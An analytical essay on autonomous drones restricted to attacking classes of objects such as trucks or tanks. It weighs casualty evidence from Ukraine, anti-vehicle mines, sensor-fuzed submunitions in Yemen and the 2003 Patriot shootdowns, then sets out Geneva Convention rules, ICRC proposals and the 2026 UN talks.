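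Tests of a detector measure only whether it assigns the right class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trucks are on a road, of which 70 are driven by soldiers and carry military supplies, 10 carry wounded soldiers and 20 belong to civilians. A drone limited to the class "truck" and equipped with a flawless detector would have a precision of 100 percent, but 30 out of 100 attacks would still hit a truck with protected people in it. Those 30 would not appear as errors in the test results, because each vehicle was correctly labelled as a truck.

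In Kabul, people watched a car for eight hours and still got its status wrong, so requiring a person to approve each strike does not guarantee that civilians will be safe. But those people were trying to work out who the driver was, and there were facts that would have corrected them, including his employer and the child in the video. A drone limited to tanks would have ignored the Corolla, but one set to attack cars would have hit it without anyone asking who was inside.

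If a commander wrongly assumes that the trucks on a certain road are military, that mistake applies to every civilian truck the drones encounter there, whereas the analysts' mistake in Kabul involved a single car.

### Civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine

The largest body of evidence about small drones and civilian vehicles comes from the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine and mostly concerns drones with human pilots. According to the latest monthly figures from UN Ukraine, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, which was 19 percent of all civilian casualties that month. Frontliner reported that these drones injured 710 civilians in July, the worst month on record for these weapons at the time. A temporary local ceasefire near Kherson may explain part of the fall.

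The share of civilian casualties caused by short-range drones can fall while the number rises. UN Geneva (2025) reported that these drones caused almost 30 percent of civilian casualties in January 2025, which would be about 260 people. In October 2026 they caused 448 casualties, but their share was 19 percent because other weapons were also causing far more casualties by then.

*Deadly Drones* breaks down the casualties from February 2022 to April 2025 by where people were when the drone hit them. In government-held territory, at least 81 civilians were killed and 328 injured in private vehicles, and 18 were killed and 141 injured on buses. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* gives the totals for Russian attacks there as 334 killed and 2,353 injured. People in private vehicles and buses made up about 30 percent of the dead and 20 percent of the injured.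 If the same share of deaths applied in October 2026, about 20 of the 68 would have died in vehicles. This is a rough guess because habits and defences near the front have changed since the earlier period.

Attacks on vehicles continued in April 2026. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), by ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, describes Russian strikes around Nikopol that month. One hit a civilian car on 5 April and killed one person, and another hit a passenger bus two days later and killed four.

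Drone strikes seem to have been especially deadly for people in cars. Of the civilians whom drones killed or injured in private vehicles, 20 percent died, compared with 11 percent of those on buses and 12 percent of those on foot, bicycles or mopeds. The small enclosed space may be part of the reason, although the figures do not include how many people were in each vehicle or how close the explosions were. A single attack can also greatly change the bus figures. A strike on a bus taking workers to a mining plant in Marhanets on 23 April 2025 killed 10 of the 18 civilians who died on buses.

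The pilots generally had a good view, and in footage from Kherson the cars were clearly visible. The monitors found that pilots searched large areas before closing in on moving cars, and in some cases appeared to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. An autonomous drone limited to the class "car" would do much the same.

In some of these attacks, pilots may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. About two-thirds of the casualties were men, while in Kherson the share for other weapons is generally 50 to 55 percent. The monitors suggest that pilots may have assumed men were soldiers without checking. Other pilots probably knew that they were attacking civilians, and the monitors say that some incidents may amount to the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The Straits Times reports that both sides deny targeting civilians.

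This evidence shows that many civilians drive on roads within reach of small drones, so a drone limited to attacking the class "car" or "truck" would probably encounter them. It also shows that accurate steering and a clear picture do not protect civilians when the person choosing the target is careless or intends to harm them. It does not give a casualty rate for autonomous drones.

The figures don't include the civilian vehicles that pilots looked at and decided not to attack. If pilots spared nine cars for every one they hit, leaving the choice to software that targets the class "car" could make the roads much more dangerous. If they spared hardly any, the change might make little difference, and software limited to tanks would be a clear improvement.

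The breakdown gives a rough idea of what limiting drones to vehicles could achieve. At least 83 of the 334 people killed were on foot, bicycles or mopeds, and a drone limited to cars and trucks would not have selected them. It could still have selected the cars in which 81 people died. A drone limited to tanks would not have harmed either group unless its detector made a mistake or a tank was close by.

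## The record of older weapons limited to one kind of object

Armies had weapons that attack only certain kinds of object long before small drones carried cameras. Anti-vehicle mines, sensor-fuzed submunitions and the Patriot air-defence system have all hurt people their users did not mean to attack, and researchers or official inquiries have recorded some of these casualties.

### Anti-vehicle mines

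An anti-vehicle mine lies in or beside a road until something that fits its profile sets it off. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly report by a coalition of non-governmental organisations, defines it as a mine triggered by the contact or nearness of a vehicle rather than a person. Most of these mines respond to a vehicle's weight. Others respond to its metal, its vibration, or its underside pushing over a rod. Civilian vehicles have these features too.

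Moyes gives the example of a mine that responds to 150 kilograms. A family car weighing 1,400 kilograms puts about 350 kilograms on each wheel, a four-tonne tractor about a tonne, and a loaded 12-tonne bus about three tonnes. (These are round figures, and real vehicles don't spread their weight evenly.) All three would set it off. A less sensitive mine could fail to explode under the car, but an army truck the size of the bus presses on the ground about as hard as the bus does, so no setting would make the mine explode under the truck but not the bus. Tractors are at extra risk because farmers drive them over fields and verges that other traffic avoids.

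GICHD and SIPRI jointly counted casualties from anti-vehicle mines for each year from 2015 to 2018. The civilian share was highest in 2015, at 60 percent (GICHD, 2016), and lowest in 2016, at 46 percent (Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues, *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2016*, 2017). The figures for the other two years are in *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2017* (Asylbek Kyzy, Hofmann and colleagues, 2018) and *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018* (GICHD and SIPRI, 2019).

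| Year | Incidents | People killed or injured | Casualties per incident | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 178 | 598 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 2016 | 181 | 423 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 2017 | 169 | 487 | 2.9 | 51% |
| 2018 | 199 | 569 | 2.9 | 53% |

The four counts add up to 2,077 recorded casualties from a weapon limited to vehicles. About 1,100 of them, slightly more than half, were civilians.

Civilians can make up half the casualties even when far fewer than half the vehicles are civilian. Suppose 80 mines explode under army vehicles and hurt two soldiers each, while 20 explode under buses and hurt eight civilians each. Half the casualties are then civilians (160 of 320), though only a fifth of the vehicles were civilian.

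About 40 percent of the m
 casualties in 2018 died, compared with 20 percent of the civilians whom short-range drones killed or injured in private vehicles in Ukraine. A mine explodes directly under the vehicle and usually contains more explosive than a small drone carries. Light injuries from mines may also have gone unreported, which would make the share of deaths look higher than it was.

According to GICHD, the researchers compiled the counts from reports by governments and humanitarian organisations and from news media in eight languages, and they included incidents in which they only suspected an anti-vehicle mine. Armies may conceal their losses, which would make the civilian share look too high, but deaths on remote roads may also go unreported, which would probably make it look too low. The counts don't include how many mines armies laid, so they can't be used to calculate how many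 people each mine hurts on average.

For 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded only 157 casualties from anti-vehicle mines, out of 6,279 from all mines and leftover explosives. The campaign sorts casualties differently, so this does not show that the danger has fallen since 2018. It lists another 2,077 under improvised mines, 761 under mines of unspecified type and 255 under unknown devices. A person could probably have set off most of the improvised mines, but investigators usually can't tell after an explosion how much force a mine needed. Anti-vehicle mines could therefore have caused between 157 and 3,250 of the recorded casualties, though probably nearer the lower figure.

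Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the latest edition, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counts at least 6,929 casualties from all these devices in 2025, the most since 2020. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) attributes 1,530 of them to improvised mines, which either a person or a vehicle can set off. Human Rights Watch gives the civilian share as 84 percent, or 5,078 people. But 5,078 is only 73 percent of 6,929, so the 84 percent presumably excludes people whose status nobody recorded.

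The shares from GICHD and SIPRI, though older, are better evidence about anti-vehicle mines than either percentage, because these mines hurt a different mix of people. In 2024, nearly half of all civilian casualties of known age were children, but the campaign recorded only eight children among the 157 casualties of anti-vehicle mines. GICHD's *487 casualties of anti-vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017* (2018) adds that in some countries these mines threaten civilians more than anti-personnel mines do, although international law restricts them little.

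### Sensor-fuzed submunitions

A sensor-fuzed submunition is a small explosive charge with its own sensors. A shell or bomb carries several to a place where the attacker expects to find enemy vehicles, and releases them in the air. Each scans the ground on its way down and compares what it senses, mainly heat and shape, with a stored profile of a vehicle. If it finds a match, it fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof. The search lasts seconds and covers at most a few hundred metres.

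If the submunition finds no match, it should destroy itself in the air. If that fails, it should lose power so that nobody can set it off later. Textron, which made the American version, advertised two separate self-destruct modes and a timer that would disable any leftover warhead, "leaving a clean battlefield", according to Truthout's *Meet the US firm whose internationally banned cluster bombs are killing civilians*. But a submunition explodes when it destroys itself, so fragments could hit people below even when it finds no target.

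The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty of 2008, bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions. It exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- The weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each has a design that lets it detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
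- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

According to the treaty, these conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two submunitions, meet the conditions.

Most of the conditions would reduce harm even if the sensors were poor, because they limit the number of explosions and live duds on the ground. The condition about a single target object protects civilians less than it may appear to, because it doesn't restrict the kind of object. A submunition that reliably hit buses would satisfy it. The conditions also cover the weapon's design but not its results. For example, they require a self-destruct mechanism but don't limit how often it may fail.

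### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105, the American bomb that carries Textron's submunitions, does not qualify for the exemption because it releases 40 of them, in ten canisters of four. The submunitions do have sensors, self-destruct mechanisms and deactivation timers. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined the treaty when a Saudi-led coalition used the bomb in Yemen.

By February 2016, Human Rights Watch had investigated at least five CBU-105 attacks since March 2015. One of them injured a woman and two children in their homes in the port town of Hodaida in December 2015.

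Another took place near the village of al-Amar on 27 April 2015, a market day. A witness quoted by The World (2015) said hundreds of people had come from the surrounding villages and fled when they saw the parachutes, leaving their cars, produce and livestock behind. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), residents and medical staff said submunitions exploded on impact and wounded two or three people. One witness said one of the wounded was a fighter, while others, including staff at two hospitals, said at least two were civilians.

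The injuries may have happened because a sensor matched a villager's car to its profile, or because a submunition destroyed itself above people after detecting no target. If the witnesses were right that submunitions exploded on impact, those submunitions had malfunctioned, because Textron designed them to explode above the ground. But somebody running away could easily mistake a low explosion for one on the ground.

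Photographs provide stronger evidence that some submunitions failed. Human Rights Watch (2016) published a picture of a canister with two submunitions still attached, from an attack on a cement factory's quarry in Amran on 15 February 2016. According to Eurasia Review's *Yemen*, which reprints the organisation's findings, at least three attacks left canisters with submunitions still attached, including the attack near al-Amar.

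American export rules at the time allowed no more than 1 percent of a cluster weapon's submunitions to remain unexploded, and official guidance from 2011 listed only the CBU-105's submunitions as compliant. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2016), which campaigns against these weapons, argued that the evidence from Yemen showed they did not comply. That may be right, but the photographs can't establish a failure rate without the number of bombs that were dropped. Failures also come in groups, because a canister that does not release its submunitions leaves up to four on the ground. The backup mechanisms evidently did not prevent this, possibly because a submunition has to leave its canister before its self-destruct sequence begins.

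Five or six people in total were injured in Hodaida and al-Amar, a small number for bombs with 40 submunitions each. This may be because submunitions without a target normally do no harm, as Textron claims, or because people saw the parachutes and ran. Unexploded submunitions remained a danger to anyone who picked them up. The witness at al-Amar said he wanted to keep what he had found away from children who might play with it.

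### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It can attack both aircraft and missiles, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq its assigned task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its intended targets therefore had nobody aboard.

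On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one, and nobody was hurt. The battery had mistakenly tracked the F-16, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

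The Patriot was not fully autonomous in these cases, because operators were watching and could intervene. But the Defense Science Board described its operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have too little time to examine each track. In Iraq, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that the Patriots protected, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

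The board also blamed the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, which performed "very poorly". It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also blamed the lack of a shared picture of the sky. Each battery could get little information from other radars or from aircraft, and some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. The board cautioned that the incidents involved a complex chain of failures, and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

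A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's target profile for anti-radiation missiles was too broad. The profile covered many types from around the world, when it could have covered only those that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's flight path fitted it. The inquiry also concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery, whose crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, was working without its full communications equipment.

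According to SpaceNews's summary of the American findings, the Patriot had been given "too much autonomy". The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but a July 2003 army briefing suggests this alone would not have been enough. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded. An operator without those skills would have had little basis for overruling the software.

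In these shootdowns, as in the invented example of the trucks, rare errors added up because non-targets greatly outnumbered targets. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements, which corresponds to two aircraft and nine missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The error rate per sighting was even lower, because many batteries could see the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings in the millions. A system can therefore be wrong less than once in a million sightings and still direct nearly a fifth of its attacks at the wrong object.

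The board nonetheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, probably destroyed them all, and prevented any damage or deaths from them. The Patriot's errors have to be weighed against the lives it may have saved, which is harder to do for a drone that searches for trucks.

### How far the comparison with drones holds

The older weapons differ from an autonomous drone in how long they are active, what they sense and how they meet their targets.

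| Weapon | Time active | What it senses | How it meets objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Up to decades | Weight, metal, vibration or contact | Waits in one spot |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Seconds | Mainly heat and shape | Searches a small area as it falls |
| Patriot in 2003 | Weeks, with a crew | Radar tracks | Watches a large area of sky from one place |
| Autonomous drone | Minutes to hours | Usually a camera image | Flies in search of targets |

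Mines can remain active for years and hurt people long after the fighting has moved on. A drone that explodes or runs out of power within the hour can't do that unless it becomes a dud. This difference is important, but it weakens the comparison between mines and drones less than one might expect. GICHD found that the vast majority of anti-vehicle mine casualties in 2015 happened in conflicts that were still going on. Some of those mines may have been in place for months, but civilians were using the roads while the armies were still fighting, so they would have been exposed to drones there too.

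A better reason to expect drones to do less harm than mines is that a mine's sensor is crude. On the quieter road in the invented example, with five civilian trucks to each military one, a mine that any truck sets off would hit a civilian truck about 83 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a drone with the detector. On the busier road, the figures would be 98 percent for the mine and 51 percent for the drone. A good detector could therefore spare many of the people a mine would hurt, though the advantage shrinks as civilian traffic grows.

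The drone loses this advantage if its users set it to attack any truck, because it would then hit civilian trucks in the same proportion as the mine does. The civilian share in the mine counts is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from drones set to attack "truck" or "vehicle", but a poor one for drones limited to tanks.

In other ways, a searching drone can be more dangerous than a mine. A mine can't strike a truck that stays off its patch of road, and people can mark it, fence it off or learn to take another route. A drone may find the same truck at a petrol station, in a farmyard or outside a house, so drivers can't avoid it by learning which roads are dangerous. Unlike the users of a searching drone, the people who lay a mine can also check what is near the exact spot where it may explode.

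Sensor-fuzed submunitions are closer to drones because they search for targets, and the comparison suggests that the area and duration of the search matter. The submunitions finish searching within seconds, and someone who fires them at a column of tanks can have a fairly recent idea of what is within a few hundred metres of the tanks. A drone that flies for an hour may reach places that its users have not looked at that day. The failed canisters in Yemen also show why tests have to cover the whole weapon. Testing only how well released submunitions recognised vehicles or destroyed themselves would have missed the ones that never left the canister.

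The Patriot cases are most relevant to misclassification, because the software classified crewed aircraft as uncrewed objects. Drones are likely to face worse versions of some of the same difficulties. Coalition aircraft carried equipment to identify themselves, and some crews still died when identification failed, but an ordinary civilian truck has no such equipment. Air forces also plan and record their flights, so investigators could compare two errors with 41,000 flights, whereas nobody keeps a similar record of trucks on a road in a war zone.

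To the Patriot battery's crew, the Tornado looked like a missile that might kill them within a minute, so they had a strong reason to fire without further checks. A supply truck, by contrast, seldom poses that kind of threat to the people who launched the drone. If they wait, they may lose the chance to destroy the truck, but they will usually survive. The need for speed that justified the Patriot's automatic operation is therefore a weaker argument for a drone that hunts trucks, although jamming may still prevent its users from checking the target.

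Conditions for investigating the Patriot's errors were also unusually good. The dead were British and American, so their own governments had strong reason to find out what had happened, and investigators could question the operators. After a drone strike behind enemy lines, the other side will have the wreckage but won't be able to question the people who chose the settings.

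## Whether a limit to objects is enough under the laws of war

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. The United States does accept many of its rules as customary law. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules cover every attack, including attacks on objects.

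Suppose a commander wants to stop ammunition reaching an enemy brigade and launches a drone at 10:00 to search ten kilometres of road for an hour (the details are invented). The drone's target class is "military truck", and it explodes on the first truck it selects. It has no link that would let anyone watch or stop it. On each of the previous two mornings, scouts counted 40 trucks on the road during that hour and judged that 38 belonged to the army. A petrol station is near one end of the ten kilometres.

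Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because people have to make the legal judgements and nobody makes any after activation. It cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from when someone lays the mine. On this view, the commander has to judge at 10:00 every strike the drone could make anywhere on the ten kilometres before 11:00. The ICRC's reading makes more sense of the rules, because if the attack began only when the drone selected a truck, the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would start when nobody was deciding anything.

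### Distinction and doubt

Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck taking shells to the brigade meets both conditions.

Before launch, the commander can judge what kind of traffic uses the road at that hour. Suppose the drone has the detector from the earlier example, which flags 95 percent of military trucks and 2 percent of civilian ones. If 38 military trucks and two civilian ones are on the road, the chance that the drone's one strike hits a civilian truck is about one in 900.

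If a nearby town begins to evacuate at 10:15 and 190 civilian trucks join the road, the chance rises to about one in ten, even though the drone and its settings have not changed.

Whether the launch was lawful depends partly on how the law treats mistaken strikes. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. By contrast, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an army might lawfully use an autonomous anti-tank weapon near civilian construction vehicles if destroying the enemy's armour was critical, no more discriminate weapon was available and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the military advantage.

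The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack, so a strike on a civilian truck is an attack on a civilian object, which no military gain can justify. The article treats the same strike as a risk of a larger operation, which a commander can weigh much like harm to bystanders. The ICRC's approach fits the protocol better, because a truck that the drone flies into is the object attacked. Applied strictly, though, it would rule out any weapon that ever hits the wrong target, and human pilots make that mistake too. "Reasonably expect" must allow for some error, but no treaty gives a figure. A risk of one in 900 is probably acceptable, but one in ten probably isn't if the commander had reason to think that the town might evacuate.

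The protocol also requires attackers to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not serving the military if there is doubt. The commander can apply this presumption to the class before launch, for example by leaving out ordinary commercial trucks or raising the detector's threshold. After launch, there may be good reason to doubt that a particular truck is serving the military, but nobody is there to consider it. The detector's score can't settle the doubt, because it reflects the truck's appearance and not its use.

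### Weighing harm to civilians

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The commander's estimate must cover the whole search area, including the petrol station, where a strike could hurt about a hundred times as many bystanders as on an empty road. The commander could remove that stretch from the search area before launch, but a truck might still stop beside a bus elsewhere.

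The ICRC includes indirect harm in the estimate if the attacker can reasonably foresee it. If a drone destroys a truck taking fuel to a hospital's generator, patients might die hours later and many kilometres away.

The military advantage of destroying a target can change too. Destroying a truck full of shells gains more than destroying the same truck when it comes back empty, and the two may look identical from above. If the brigade withdraws at 10:30, destroying one of its supply trucks may gain very little.

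Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that commanders should measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes serve a single, limited aim. Its example is a group of loitering weapons that strike radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. Sending five drones to cut off the brigade's ammunition just before a battle might qualify, but sending them to destroy whatever trucks they found during an ordinary week probably would not. In that case, the commander would have to justify each strike by the value of one truck.

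Harm to enemy soldiers in the truck does not count as civilian harm. Wounded soldiers are a harder case, because the rule mentions only civilians and lawyers disagree about whether harm to other protected people should also count.

### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least.

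The commander can control much of this before launch. The scouts could watch for a third morning, or the drone could search three kilometres instead of ten, or fly during a curfew when civilians stay off the road. The commander could also use a different weapon. The ICRC argues that if another available weapon would have allowed a precaution, attackers can't excuse its absence by saying that an autonomous weapon made it impossible. If a piloted drone on a fibre-optic cable can reach the road and let someone see each truck before the strike, the commander may have to use it.

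The same rule can favour the autonomous drone. If no piloted drone can reach the road and the only alternative is to shell it, the autonomous drone may well be the less dangerous choice.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the example, the commander may hear about the evacuation at 10:16 but can do nothing about it until 11:00. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two. The drone searches for an hour, so there is far more time for the facts to change.

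The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off. If a weapon doesn't allow this, it should destroy or disable itself once it no longer has a military purpose, and it should have a backup in case that fails. A timer limits how long a mistake can last, but one that runs until 11:00 doesn't protect people who join the road at 10:15.

### Soldiers who surrender

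Article 41 forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are too badly hurt to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape. The ban applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that a person is in one of these situations.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* emphasizes the phrase "in the circumstances". An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is wounded, but a distant pilot or gunner often can't, and the law does not hold them to the same standard. Under the Rendulic Rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

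The article accepts that people or "combat systems" must be able to recognise and respond to an expressed intention to surrender. Without this requirement, an army could avoid its duty towards people who surrender by choosing weapons that detect less. Many drones limited to vehicles might not meet the requirement.

The limit to trucks also complicates the legal question. If a driver hears the drone, stops, gets out and raises his hands, the drone is still attacking the truck, which remains enemy equipment that an army may generally destroy. The explosion could kill him if he is standing five metres away. It is arguable whether Article 41 covers him, because he is not the object of the attack. The proportionality rule, as worded, does not cover him because he is not a civilian.

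Before launch, the commander can judge whether surrenders are likely, for instance because the brigade is falling apart, but a particular driver decides whether to surrender only later. States also disagree about what a white flag means. According to research that the ICRC cites, Belgium and France are among the states that take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

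### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those that target people and those whose effects a user can't adequately understand, predict and explain. They would allow others within limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the situation, with use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, where feasible.

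The ban on unpredictable weapons might be the part of the ICRC's proposal that affects drones with cameras the most. The ICRC gives weapons that use machine learning as an example of weapons likely to be unpredictable, and nearly every modern detector uses machine learning. Elsewhere in the paper, the concern is software that changes its behaviour after launch. A detector that stops learning before launch does not do that, though it can still fail in conditions that its training did not cover. States could therefore read the proposal as banning most camera-guided autonomous drones or only a few of them.

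The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", not those that become military through their location, purpose or use. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may become one when troops are about to cross. Either can lose that status within minutes, whereas a tank keeps it for as long as it is a working enemy tank. Since the commander has to judge every possible strike in advance, the ICRC wants targets whose status will probably not change during the hour. It adds that such objects are usually easier to tell from civilian ones.

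The table applies both reasons to trucks and fuel tanks, with a tank for comparison.

| Object | Military by nature? | Could its status change within the hour? | Could a camera tell it from a civilian object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working enemy tank | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Truck built for the army | Arguably | Sometimes, for example if it starts to carry only wounded soldiers | Only if civilians don't drive the same model |
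| Commercial truck that the army has borrowed | No, by use | Yes | No |
| Fuel tank inside a military depot | Arguably | Rarely | Not from the tank alone |
| Fuel tank at a petrol station | No | Yes, if it starts or stops supplying an army | Not from the tank alone |

The ICRC's list of such objects includes "typical military vehicles" but does not mention trucks or fuel tanks. The standard 1987 commentary on the protocol is broader and includes transports and depots that armed forces use directly. A state that wanted to attack trucks could rely on the commentary and claim to respect the limit.

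Army trucks therefore meet the first of the ICRC's reasons fairly well and the second badly. A drone limited to a distinctive army model that no civilian owns might satisfy both. But if the army drives the same trucks as the local farmers, "military truck" is a legal category that the camera can't detect.

Fuel tanks make a worse class, because their legal status depends on the site they are in and the people they supply. An army would also lose less by giving up this class, because storage tanks stay in place. A planner can choose one from a photograph and send a drone to that spot, so the drone doesn't need to choose a target. The proposed limit would make an army miss real military opportunities against trucks, because they move.

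Limiting the situations in which a drone is used might protect more people than limiting the types of object it can attack. If there are no civilians on the road, any truck there is probably military, so limiting the drone to objects that are military by nature adds little. That limit matters when the commander is wrong about the civilians. A drone limited to tanks would ignore most of the evacuees who appear at 10:15, but one limited to trucks might attack them. Neither the limit on situation nor the limit on type protects wounded soldiers inside a vehicle of the permitted type.

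The ICRC cites past weapons bans to support its proposals. It considers the most successful to be those on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, which states adopted before armies had come to rely on these weapons. With mines, states tried restrictions first and then banned only those that a person triggers. That is a good precedent for banning weapons that target people, but a weak one for strictly limiting weapons that target vehicles, since anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The argument for acting early is also weaker now that armies are testing drones against fuel sites.

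### The case for existing law

Opponents of new rules can argue from the ICRC's own reasoning. If sending a drone among civilian vehicles is already an indiscriminate attack, a treaty that repeats this adds nothing for armies that obey the law, and armies that break the law may ignore the treaty too.

They can also argue that categories are a poor guide to danger. An army truck on a closed military road at night may be a safer target than a tank parked outside a block of flats. A rule based only on type would allow the attack on the tank and forbid the one on the truck, though the ICRC's full proposal would forbid both unless civilians were absent. The existing rules require an assessment of the particular attack, whose circumstances determine who gets hurt.

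Russia takes this side. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said he found no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to decide how people should control these weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also claimed that the weapons have great advantages that could reduce harm. His statement included no evidence for this, and Russia is not neutral, since Ukraine accuses it of carrying out the Zaporizhzhia strike.

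In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and that self-destruct mechanisms could reduce the danger from unexploded weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* likewise describes autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

This can be true of drones limited to objects, but it depends on what the drone replaces. Civilians are probably safer if it replaces shelling, and less safe if it replaces a pilot who would have turned away from the evacuees. An army could also keep to object limits voluntarily, so the argument supports the limits better than it supports leaving them out of a treaty.

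The weakest point in the case for existing law is that states disagree, according to the ICRC, about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from it. Türkiye, for example, put its reservations on record in September. An automatic United Nations transcript records its delegate as saying that references to human control set no new standard and do not require constant direct control, and that Türkiye is not bound by the protocol. Two commanders who both claim to follow existing law could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the road.

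### The case for a treaty

Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. A drone that attacks trucks would be restricted if humans could meaningfully control it, and banned if not.

Clear limits are easier to check than general principles. An officer can check before launch whether a drone's target list includes trucks and whether its timer is set to ten minutes. Checking whether expected harm is "excessive" is harder, and an army usually makes that judgement in secret and then investigates itself. Austria's delegate made a related argument at the September meeting, that without legal clarity a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

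Campaigners also worry about delay, because an army that has bought thousands of truck-hunting drones and trained its troops to use them will be less willing to give them up. The UN human rights office says that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states ban them. Limiting a drone to objects gives little protection against this if the limit is only a setting, because someone who obtains the drone may be able to change its list of targets.

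A treaty would not bind states that refused to join, which might include those with the most drones. It could still affect these states somewhat, as bans on other weapons have made some non-members more reluctant to use or sell those weapons.

### The 2026 talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. The convention's group of governmental experts had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

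The wording on targets became weaker during 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, asked states to limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of strikes, and to restrict the weapons to "military objects". The protocol does not define that phrase. If it means military objectives of any kind, the restriction only repeats existing law. The ICRC cites the paragraph as an earlier version of its own limit to objects that are military objectives by nature.

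By July the draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC complained in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also did not ban targeting people. The ICRC still supported the draft as a basis for negotiation, but proposed a new paragraph to fill each gap.

The group adopted its final elements on 4 September with the agreement of all 128 parties, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). States very probably did not restore the by-nature limit. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, did not mention it when he summarised the elements the following week, and Austria complained that a few delegations had caused important paragraphs to be deleted at the last minute. It is less clear whether the looser request to limit types of target remained.

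The group's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood criticise as too broad, covers drones limited to attacking objects. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the group adopted the text that only what a system can do matters, not its purpose. A drone that its makers intended only for attacking trucks is therefore covered if it can kill the driver.

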